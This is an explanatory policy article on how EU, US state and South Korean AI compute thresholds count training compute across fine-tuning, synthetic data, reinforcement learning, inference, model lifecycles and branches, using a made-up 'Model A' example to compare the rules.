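# Counting compute across fine-tuning, derivative models and split training runs for AI thresholds

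## Why a compute threshold needs a rule for adding up training

A compute threshold is a fixed number of arithmetic operations used in training an AI model, above which the model's developer takes on extra legal duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The European Union, South Korea and several US states have such thresholds. To apply one, a regulator needs to know the model's total training compute. Companies now build models in stages, often on top of models that other companies trained, so lawmakers have to decide which training counts toward the total. A provision that decides this is called an aggregation rule.

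An AI model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. It measures an amount of work, although chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for speed (FLOP per second). The paper gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

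### Two ways to estimate the number

Nobody counts the operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two standard estimates. One starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments developers split text into. The 6 comes from the operations each token requires per parameter, with two in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

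The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. For these, P should include only the active parameters, as Erben, Negele and colleagues advise in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

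C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that peak the chips actually reach. The Commission gives the example of an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that is roughly 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation affects the total considerably. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips are idle much of the time until data arrives or earlier steps finish.

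Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. The Commission lets providers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical, since the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for a model that exceeds the threshold by a factor of ten, but when a model is close to the threshold, the choice of method or of which training to include can determine whether the model crosses it.

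### Where the lines are

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This test is indicative and allows exceptions. Providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties. The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to carry systemic risk, so its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

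The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 package of amendments called the Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but not the general-purpose AI rules. The 10^25 threshold itself may change. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because they found that the current threshold catches too many older models. In April 2026, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass the current threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

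In the United States the number is 10^26, and it comes from the states:

- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended definition is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).
- Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

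South Korea also uses 10^26, but only together with two other conditions, which Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists as cutting-edge technology and a likely wide and significant impact on fundamental rights. The rules took effect on January 22, 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for most investigations and fines.

Erben and colleagues put the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's upper threshold and well below the American one.

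Compute appeals to lawmakers as a first filter because it tends to rise with a model's abilities, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. Heim and Koessler defend using it to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but concede that it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

### Training in stages

The filter was easiest to apply when one long run accounted for nearly all of the work. Five terms describe what developers do now.

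Pre-training is the long initial run in which a model learns general patterns from a huge dataset, typically by predicting the next token. Fine-tuning further trains an already trained model, changing its weights, usually with a smaller, more selective dataset. Reinforcement learning, which developers often use as a kind of fine-tuning, has the model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights towards behaviour that scored well. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one model, for instance by averaging them.

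In 2024 a regulator could almost ignore the compute used after pre-training. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute. The largest share they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model. Erben and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, also roughly 1% of its pre-training compute.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Erben and colleagues remark that a year earlier they would probably not have anticipated the shift toward post-training. This is only one data point, because most developers don't publish how they divide their compute. If the later stages make up 1% of the total, leaving them out matters only for a model within about 1% of the threshold. If they make up 20%, it matters for every model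 whose pre-training took between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because the pre-training figure would be below the EU's upper threshold and the full total above it.

The stages of training are also now spread over time and across developers. Developers update a released model repeatedly, and Erben and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one. Some developers train parallel branches and merge them. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can continue training it. A single product may therefore result from a pre-training run at one company, a year of updates there, and a round of reinforcement learning somewhere else, with no single stage obviously being "the training run".

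Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute. They argued that the known statistical links between compute and performance describe pre-training, that fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter, and that measuring again after every round would be impractical because there are so many rounds, often at other companies. The claim about size is much less accurate now, but the practical objection still applies and gets harder to answer as more people build on the same models.

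### Four questions

The two simplest rules both fail. If the law counted each run separately, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, stop, train it with another 9 × 10^24, and never pass the EU threshold of 10^25. If the law counted all the compute used to train a model and its ancestors, no matter who did the training, a student who took an afternoon to adapt a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would become responsible for a model at five times the threshold. Any workable rule lies between these two, and lawmakers have to answer four questions to write one.

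1. Which operations count? Updating the weights plainly does. It is less obvious what to do about the computation that goes into generating artificial training data, into experiments that fail, or into a second model that grades the first one's answers. The EU's answer covers more than the updates themselves.
2. Which earlier models count? A new model may begin from another model's weights, combine several sets of weights, or learn from a teacher's outputs. Each route passes on some of the benefit of earlier training, but not always in proportion to its cost. Erben and colleagues point out that merging two independently trained models could add up their compute without a matching gain in ability, so a rule that counts both in full would discourage a useful technique.
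3. Whose training counts? The total might include only what one company did, or also what others did before it. This also decides who carries the duties. The EU, for example, treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
4. Over what period? A count might end when the model first reaches customers, or it might stay open for as long as anybody keeps training it. An open count can carry a model over a threshold years after its release, through a series of updates that were each too small to notice.

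California's legislators wrote a one-sentence rule for this. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. New York's lawmakers adopted the same words. The wording leaves room for argument about which other changes count, how to treat the earlier model, who "the developer" is and when counting stops.

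SB 53 also offers some official guidance on what makes a good rule. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether people can tell before they start training that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether an outsider could verify it. A rule that counts other companies' training far back in a model's history does poorly on these criteria, because a company that downloads a model may have no reliable figure for what went into it, and neither may the regulator. A rule that counts only the company's own training is much easier to apply, but it can miss most of the training behind the finished model.

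### The example of Model A

A made-up case makes the different rules easier to compare. Model A has 100 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. (The Commission's annex has a much smaller "Model A" of its own, which is unrelated.) The design-based formula gives

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation, would need about 26 days for this.

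Another company then trains Model A on about 3.3 trillion more tokens. For a model of this size, that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22% of the original compute. Such a fine-tune would be enormous by 2024 standards, but looks plausible after R1.

The two amounts add up to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which passes 10^25 even though neither amount does alone. The example's figures are assumed to be exact because the margin is only 10%, less than the error the Commission tolerates in an estimate.

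The same example applies to the American laws if every FLOP figure is ten times larger. The original run is then 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the added training 2 × 10^25 and the sum 1.1 × 10^26. The model could, for example, have a trillion parameters and train on the same numbers of tokens. The added training is still 22% of the original run, and the sum is again just above the threshold.

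## Which operations enter the count

The European Commission lists the operations to count in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. That enforcement has begun. The Commission's AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

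### A narrow count and a cumulative count

The annex defines training compute in two ways. The narrow count, used for ordinary general-purpose models, covers compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The wider count, cumulative training compute, is used for models with systemic risk. A provider can't tell which kind of model it has until it has calculated the compute, so the Commission also prescribes the cumulative count for determining whether a model has systemic risk. In practice, a provider compares the narrow count with 10^23 FLOP and the cumulative count with 10^25 FLOP.

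The word "cumulative" comes from the AI Act. The EU's legislators explained it in recital 111, part of the preamble that helps readers interpret the Act. The cumulative amount includes the computation for anything that is "intended to enhance" the model's capabilities and happens "prior to deployment". The legislators' examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

The Commission decided that a complete list was not feasible, because methods vary too much and change too fast. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to parameter updates. This shifts the test from the developer's intention to the effect on the model. Safety training therefore counts because it updates the parameters, even though a developer could argue that teaching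 a model to refuse dangerous requests is not "intended to enhance" its capabilities. Erben and colleagues also favour counting safety training, since it is often hard to tell safety techniques from capability techniques and some serve both purposes.

Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips typically work about twice as fast when each number takes up half as many bits, so a developer using shorter numbers can perform more operations in the same time. There is little reason to weight operations by precision, however. Erben and colleagues note that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

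Three months earlier, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) had proposed a different boundary, which excluded activities carried out before the large pre-training run, such as prototyping, small test runs and the search for good training settings. The final version has no such cut-off. A cut-off in time is easy to apply, but this one was hard to reconcile with the same draft's inclusion of synthetic data, which a developer may well generate before pre-training starts.

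### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data that a model has produced. If the data is not publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the forward passes used to generate it, including those for data the developer discards. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The forward passes for all 100 count, because the developer had to generate 100 to get those 10.

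This can add a lot. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which is 2 of the 6 operations per parameter per token that training takes. Suppose a model with P parameters generates N tokens, and its developer keeps a tenth of them and trains the model on those once:

- generating the data takes 2 × P × N = 2PN
- training on the kept tenth takes 6 × P × N/10 = 0.6PN
- the total is 2.6PN

The total is more than four times the compute of the training step. More generally, if the developer keeps a fraction k of the tokens, the total is 1 + 1/(3k) times the compute of the training step. The multiple is 1.33 if the developer keeps every token and about 34 if the developer keeps one in a hundred.

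Model A, the example from the previous section, has 100 billion parameters and took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Suppose that before release its developer has it generate 5 trillion tokens and trains it on the best 500 billion. Generation takes 10^24 FLOP and the extra training takes 3 × 10^23. All the training together comes to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting generation as well raises the total to 1.03 × 10^25, which pushes it over the EU's upper threshold.

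The size of the generating model matters too. If a model ten times larger had written the data, generation would have taken 20PN instead of 2PN. The provider may not know the size of a model that it can reach only through another company's servers. The Commission's consultation draft let providers use reasonable estimates in such cases, as long as they documented their method. The final annex has no separate allowance for synthetic data, only the general 30% error margin, which is little help to a provider that doesn't know the generator's size to within a factor of ten.

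Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This is sensible for data found on the web, but the exemption as written does not depend on who published the data. If Model A's developer posted its dataset online, it could argue that the 10^24 FLOP used to generate the data no longer counts, which would bring the model back under the threshold. The Commission might answer that the developer would also have to publish the nine-tenths it discarded, but the annex doesn't settle the point.

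### What the Commission leaves out

Besides public synthetic data, the list of exclusions covers:

- Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). This measures the model without improving it.
- Exploratory research that leads to better training techniques, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data. These improve the model only through lessons that humans learn from them.
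- The training of auxiliary models. A reward model scores the main model's outputs, for example, and a value function predicts how well an attempt will turn out. The Commission gives no reason for this exclusion, but Erben and colleagues point to a likely one: it is exceptionally difficult to work out how much a helper's training adds to the main model's abilities.
- Recomputed activations. Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass, which the backward pass needs again. To save memory, developers often delete some of them and calculate them a second time. Again there is no stated reason, but the repeated arithmetic produces the same model. Repeating an entire forward pass would raise the cost per token from 6P to 8P, so without this exclusion two developers could train identical models and report totals a third apart.

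The training of teacher models used in distillation is also exempt, whereas the training behind merged weights counts.

A provider who estimates compute from chip-hours has to apply these exclusions carefully, because hardware records include everything the chips did. Erben and colleagues warn that these records don't show which operations belonged to which technique.

The exclusion for research is probably the largest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but probably more compute to develop once experiments are included. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If all of this compute were counted, it would be hard to divide among models, because one experiment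 can inform several later models.

Compute spent on discarded samples counts, but these are hard to distinguish from failed experiments, which are excluded. If a developer generates a billion samples and keeps ten million, the compute used to generate all billion counts. If it instead decides the method doesn't work and starts again with another, the compute for the first billion doesn't count. The total therefore depends heavily on how the developer describes its own work.

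The wording also refers only to human learning. If an AI system designs the experiments, reads the results and changes the training recipe, the compute may not have helped "only through lessons learnt by humans", so a strict reader could count it. That would add a large, hard-to-measure quantity to the total, which the Commission seems unlikely to have intended.

### The Joint Research Centre study's framework

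Erben and colleagues drew the line elsewhere. They call their approach "inclusionary by-default". A provider presumes that all computation directly contributing to parameter updates in the final model counts, and leaves an operation out only if it makes no such contribution. For doubtful cases they ask:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs specific to this model, which depend on the model's current state?

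If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. Question 2 is about reuse. If a developer could use the same output to train another model, Erben and colleagues treat it like an ordinary dataset and don't count the compute used to make it.

Erben and colleagues' clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, the system searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and then trained on the result, which took about 10^11 FLOP. The search used roughly 540 times as much compute as the training, so counting only weight updates would capture about 0.2% of the total. Erben and colleagues include the search because it produced examples tailored to the network's skill at that moment, which would have been much less useful for training a different network.

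Auxiliary models are harder. Here the example is Tülu 405B, whose developer, AllenAI, published the details of its training. One stage was direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer collects answers to a set of prompts, some from the model itself and some from other models.
2. Another capable model grades the answers, and the developer pairs better answers with worse ones.
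3. A frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, calculates how probable it finds each answer.
4. The developer trains the model on the pairs, using the reference model's probabilities as a baseline.

Erben and colleagues leave out the answers and the grades, since other developers could reuse them. They include the reference model's probabilities, which are useless for training any other model. The count is therefore 2 operations per parameter per token for the reference model and 6 for the training. With 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens,

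8 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is about one part in 80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model, but the average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call that gain marginal, but they warn that techniques that use so little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that bear on systemic risk. No rule for adding up operations will detect such improvements.

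Unlike the Commission's cumulative count, the framework leaves out the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even when the model wrote the data for its own training, as with some of Tülu's answers. Model A's 5 trillion generated tokens would therefore add nothing, and the model would stay under the threshold. Besides the argument from reuse, Erben and colleagues object that auditors can hardly tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. They also point out that the compute used for each kept sample depends on how many others the developer rejected. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

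These are good reasons to exempt data from elsewhere, but they are much weaker when a company generates data with its own model, on its own chips, for its own use. The company then has the logs, including the rejected samples, and the data may never reach another developer. In any case, the Commission had little room to follow the proposal because recital 111 names synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

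A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other. One produces images, for example, and the other learns to spot the fakes. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both. The same reasoning seems to apply to a value function that learns alongside the main model, but the Commission excludes value functions by name.

The study also proposes two practical rules, neither of which the Commission adopted. Under the first, providers would report a hardware-based and a design-based estimate, and the regulator would use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). Under the second, providers would not have to track in detail operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for them. This exemption would save work, but it could change whether a model near a threshold exceeds it. If a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and minor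 operations accounted for 19% of that, the provider could report 9.7 × 10^24, which is below 10^25. Erben and colleagues reply that the thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by factors of ten. The exemption seems less modest now that fine-tuning is no longer a tiny share of the compute.

### Reinforcement-learning rollouts

In reinforcement learning, each attempt a model makes at a task is called a rollout. Generating a rollout requires only forward passes, so it takes about a third as much compute per token as training on it. The Commission does not mention rollouts by name, so whether they count depends on the definitions.

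The cumulative count surely includes the compute used to generate rollouts, the attempts a model produces during reinforcement learning. Rollouts contribute to the model's capabilities, and they are also private synthetic data, so even those the developer discards count. Running a reward model to score the attempts probably counts as well, since the Commission excludes only the compute used to train it. Erben and colleagues likewise count the compute used to run frozen preference models, but not the compute used to train them.

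It is less clear whether rollouts belong in the narrow count. A rollout doesn't change any weights by itself, and the Commission's instructions on generated data refer only to the cumulative count. If generating training data already contributed directly to parameter updates, the two definitions would be nearly the same. But the developer can't calculate the update without the rollout, and a fresh rollout depends on the model's current state. Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase as the Commission, "directly contributing to parameter updates", and include self-play with reinforcement learning under it.

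Their reading seems better. It keeps the two counts distinct, because data that a developer generates once and stores would enter only the cumulative count. It also avoids the AlphaGo Zero problem of ignoring nearly all the work. But a provider could reasonably defend the opposite view until the Commission or a court decides.

Counting rollouts can determine whether a small model crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^22 FLOP on pre-training, 10^22 on rollouts, and 1.5 × 10^22 on training with half of the rollout tokens. The narrow count, which excludes the rollouts, is 9.5 × 10^22, below the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. Including them brings the total to 1.05 × 10^23, just above it. The American laws are similarly unclear. California's SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning, but its legislators didn't specify whether that includes the rollouts.

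### How much compute comes after pre-training

In April 2025, the Commission still described pre-training as the "vast majority" of cumulative training compute. Based on the few figures made public since then, this may no longer be a safe assumption.

The best-known figure from 2025 is the estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek's R1, which Erben and colleagues took from an Epoch AI analysis. A 2026 example is more extreme. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, the coding-software company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model. This second-hand report about a specialised coding model doesn't establish what is typical, but it does make a share above 50% plausible.

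At that share, counting only pre-training would leave out more than half of the total. It could miss a model that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, half the EU's upper threshold, even though the model's total compute exceeded that threshold.

Counting only pre-training compute would also give very different models the same total. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The article attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training and larger amounts of reinforcement learning.

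Including post-training fixes that problem, though compute still doesn't track ability perfectly. If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 used less total compute than GPT-4.5, even with post-training included. Epoch's analysts argue that additional post-training gave OpenAI a better return than additional pre-training, and that the company could not quickly scale post-training up to GPT-4.5's level of compute. Post-training's share of compute may not keep rising, since OpenAI has reportedly fixed its pre-training problems, according to SemiAnalysis, which would let it scale up that stage again.

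Readers of these figures need to check the units, because a share of chip-time or money can differ from a share of operations. In a comparison of training costs with total research costs, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of text generation. If a developer divides its chip-hours equally between pre-training at 30% of peak speed and reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP. A provider that applied the pre-training rate to every chip-hour would triple the reinforcement-learning figure.

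### Compute used to run the finished model

Compute used to run a trained model, called inference, doesn't count toward the EU threshold, even though a model often does better with more compute for each request. It can use the extra compute to reason at greater length, for instance, or to produce many answers and pick the best. Recital 111 covers only compute used before deployment, and in the consultation draft the Commission expressly excluded methods that improve a model at inference, such as scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps).

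Erben and colleagues support the exclusion because customers and other companies apply these methods later, while the threshold is aimed at the model's developer. Counting these methods would also be impractical, because a developer can't know in advance how long each customer will let the model run, and the same weights would have a different total for every user.

The objection is that developers can substitute inference compute for training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. Beyond that, performance generally levels off. In mathematics and coding, however, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

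They propose converting the excess into training compute and adding it to the count. Under their conversion, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times the usual inference compute would count as a 10^26 FLOP model, well over the EU threshold. They admit that the exact conversion varies between tasks, and that a company might find extra inference compute an expensive way to avoid regulation because it pays the added cost with every request.

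That cost is a real constraint, but it may weaken. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that new, harder tasks require a lot of inference compute, but finds that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. The objection therefore points to a real gap in what training compute measures. The proposed fix is much less convincing, because a regulator would need a conversion rate for each kind of task and would have to decide whose usage to measure.

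Erben and colleagues count inference when search or repeated sampling is part of the training procedure, as it was for AlphaGo Zero. It is less clear what to count when a company trains its next model on answers that its current model wrote for customers. Read literally, the Commission's rule on synthetic data would cover the forward passes that produced those answers, because the answers are private and model-generated. But the company ran those passes to serve its customers and would have run them even without training on the answers.

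## When the same developer keeps training

Suppose the developer of Model A releases it after an original run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and, a few months later, trains it with another 2 × 10^24. Under a running total, the combined 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is compared with the threshold. The EU and the American states all use some form of running total when one company does all the training. It is less clear how the EU counts compute for several products that branch off from one original run, or whether a company in California that builds on somebody else's model must count the compute already used to train it.

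### One pre-training run, one model

The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins when the provider starts the "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. All later work on the model by the provider, or by someone else on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, both before and after release. With this rule, the Commission does not have to decide when repeated changes have turned an old model into a new one.

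Under this rule the updated Model A is still Model A, and its total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission tells providers to monitor their compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle", which includes the time on the market, so training after release counts. This reading also makes more sense, because if the count stopped at release, a developer could publish an early version and do the rest of the training afterwards. Recital 111 could suggest that the count does stop there, since it covers only activities "prior to deployment". But it fits the Commission's reading if "deployment" means the deployment of each version, because the updated weights get all their training before they reach customers.

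A developer also cannot lower the total by presenting the second run as a fresh start. Suppose that run adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^24, mostly on general web text. It might then qualify as a large pre-training run in its own right, and so begin a new model. But the Commission also counts the compute used to train any existing weights the developer starts from, so the total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP whether or not the result is a new model, although the paperwork differs.

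### What the consultation draft would have done

In its April 2025 consultation draft, the AI Office proposed a different rule. A second large pre-training run would always have produced a "distinct model". A provider's own modification could also have produced one if it used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold. That was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the duties of all general-purpose providers, because the draft put the general-purpose threshold at 10^22, and about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. A smaller modification would only have produced a new "version" of the old model.

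Model A's extra 2 × 10^24 FLOP falls between those two numbers, so it would have created a new model for documentation but only a version for risk assessment. The lower number was so low that almost any serious update would have made a new model that needed its own documents. With 100 billion parameters, Model A reaches 3 × 10^21 FLOP after 5 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the data in its original run.

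The Commission dropped the distinction in July. The main differences for a provider are:

| Duty | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | New documents for each distinct model, updates for each version | One set per model, which the provider keeps current for the whole lifecycle |
| Public summary of training content | A separate summary for each distinct model | One summary per model, with a template to say when it needs updating |
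| Systemic-risk assessment | A separate assessment for each distinct model at suitable milestones; a new version might need another | Continuous assessment, with fuller rounds at regular intervals and before key decisions |
| Compute estimate before pre-training | Pre-training only | All planned training |

For documentation, the final rule is simpler and probably better. But "the model" may now cover several products that behave quite differently, and a company that buys one needs information about that product. A single up-to-date set of documents may provide it, depending on how carefully the provider separates the products.

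The effect on risk assessment is harder to judge. Under the draft, five successive updates of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could each have counted as a version, although together they doubled Model A's compute. Continuous assessment ought to detect that cumulative increase. But the draft set a threshold above which the provider had to treat the result as a distinct model and assess it separately, and the final guidelines set none. The Commission asks for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate", which gives the provider considerable say over when an update needs a thorough assessment.

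The lifecycle rule also extends a grace period. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this to such models throughout their lifecycle. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, all of these could be one model in law. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the duties began. It could argue that GPT-5 was a later stage of a model already on the market, which would give the company until August 2027 to comply. Under the draft, the additional training would almost certainly have made GPT-5 a distinct model, at least for documentation. The Commission probably did not mean to give a new flagship product this much time, but its wording supports the argument.

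### Two weeks to notify

Once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or its provider learns that it will, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The Commission expects providers to estimate their total before the large pre-training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. If Model A's developer planned both rounds of training from the beginning, its first estimate would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would have to notify the Commission before or soon after training began. Under the draft, it would have first estimated only the 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, and could have waited to notify until it knew that later training would push its total above the threshold.

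A developer that decides on the second round only after release can't have known in advance. But it should have been monitoring its total, and its two weeks begin when it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold. Counting from the plan rather than the crossing matters because the second round can be short. The cluster of 10,000 H100s from the earlier example performs about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. It would carry Model A past 10^25 FLOP after about three days of the second round and finish the round in six. A developer that counted its two weeks from the crossing would finish training eleven days before its deadline.

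In the notification, the provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can itself designate the model as carrying systemic risk. If it does, the duties apply from when the model met the condition. An open-source developer whose model crosses the threshold also loses its exemptions from some of the documentation duties, because the AI Act does not extend those exemptions to models with systemic risk.

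Model A's developer would have a decent case for contesting the presumption. The test is whether the model matches the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission considers how far the total exceeds 10^25. Model A is only 10% above that, while Llama 3 405B, from 2024, took more than three times as much compute as Model A in pre-training alone. But the developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If it wins, it must notify again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, and another large round of training could easily change them that much.

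The guidelines contain no equivalent for a provider that does not contest. The Commission lists only two events that trigger notification: a model crossing the threshold, and another company making a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. So a provider that notified at 1.1 × 10^25 could apparently train the same model to 5 × 10^25 without notifying again, though it would have to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date.

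### Adding up the branches

A developer often trains several products from one pre-trained model. Suppose it uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, then trains one copy of the model for mathematical reasoning and another for coding, with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each product's training compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP including pre-training, and the developer has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

The Commission's guidelines support both totals. They treat all development downstream of the pre-training run as part of one model, and say the provider should count all compute that contributes to "the model's capabilities". Read literally, this means adding the branches, which gives 1.2 × 10^25. But the threshold exists because compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and this supports the lower total. No set of weights has received 1.2 × 10^25 of training, and training the mathematics branch did not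 improve the coding branch.

Counting along the path to each set of weights seems better than summing across all branches, which would produce odd results for a provider with many small ones. The Commission notes that when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, control over the weights may help decide whether the customer or the provider has modified it. If the provider has, a literal sum could include thousands of customers' fine-tunes, none of which affects the others. A provider that wants to be safe can calculate both totals and notify when the larger one passes 10^25. If the developer later merges branches, it counts the compute used to train each of them, because the merged weights draw on them all.

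### California's running total

The American threshold of 10^26 operations has a federal predecessor in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than that number. The order gave no rule on whether fine-tuning counted, so a company could apply the threshold to a single run or to everything that had gone into the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

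California's SB 53 did not at first address later training, but the enacted version does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July, describes a developer who has trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and mentions no rule for later training. The enacted version, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its developer trained it with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That quantity has to cover "the original training run" as well as later changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The legislators describe these changes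 as "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

If one company does all the work, the later training brings the tenfold version of Model A to a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which clearly makes it a frontier model. The legislators wrote "any subsequent" and set no cut-off at release, which avoids the EU's difficulty with "prior to deployment".

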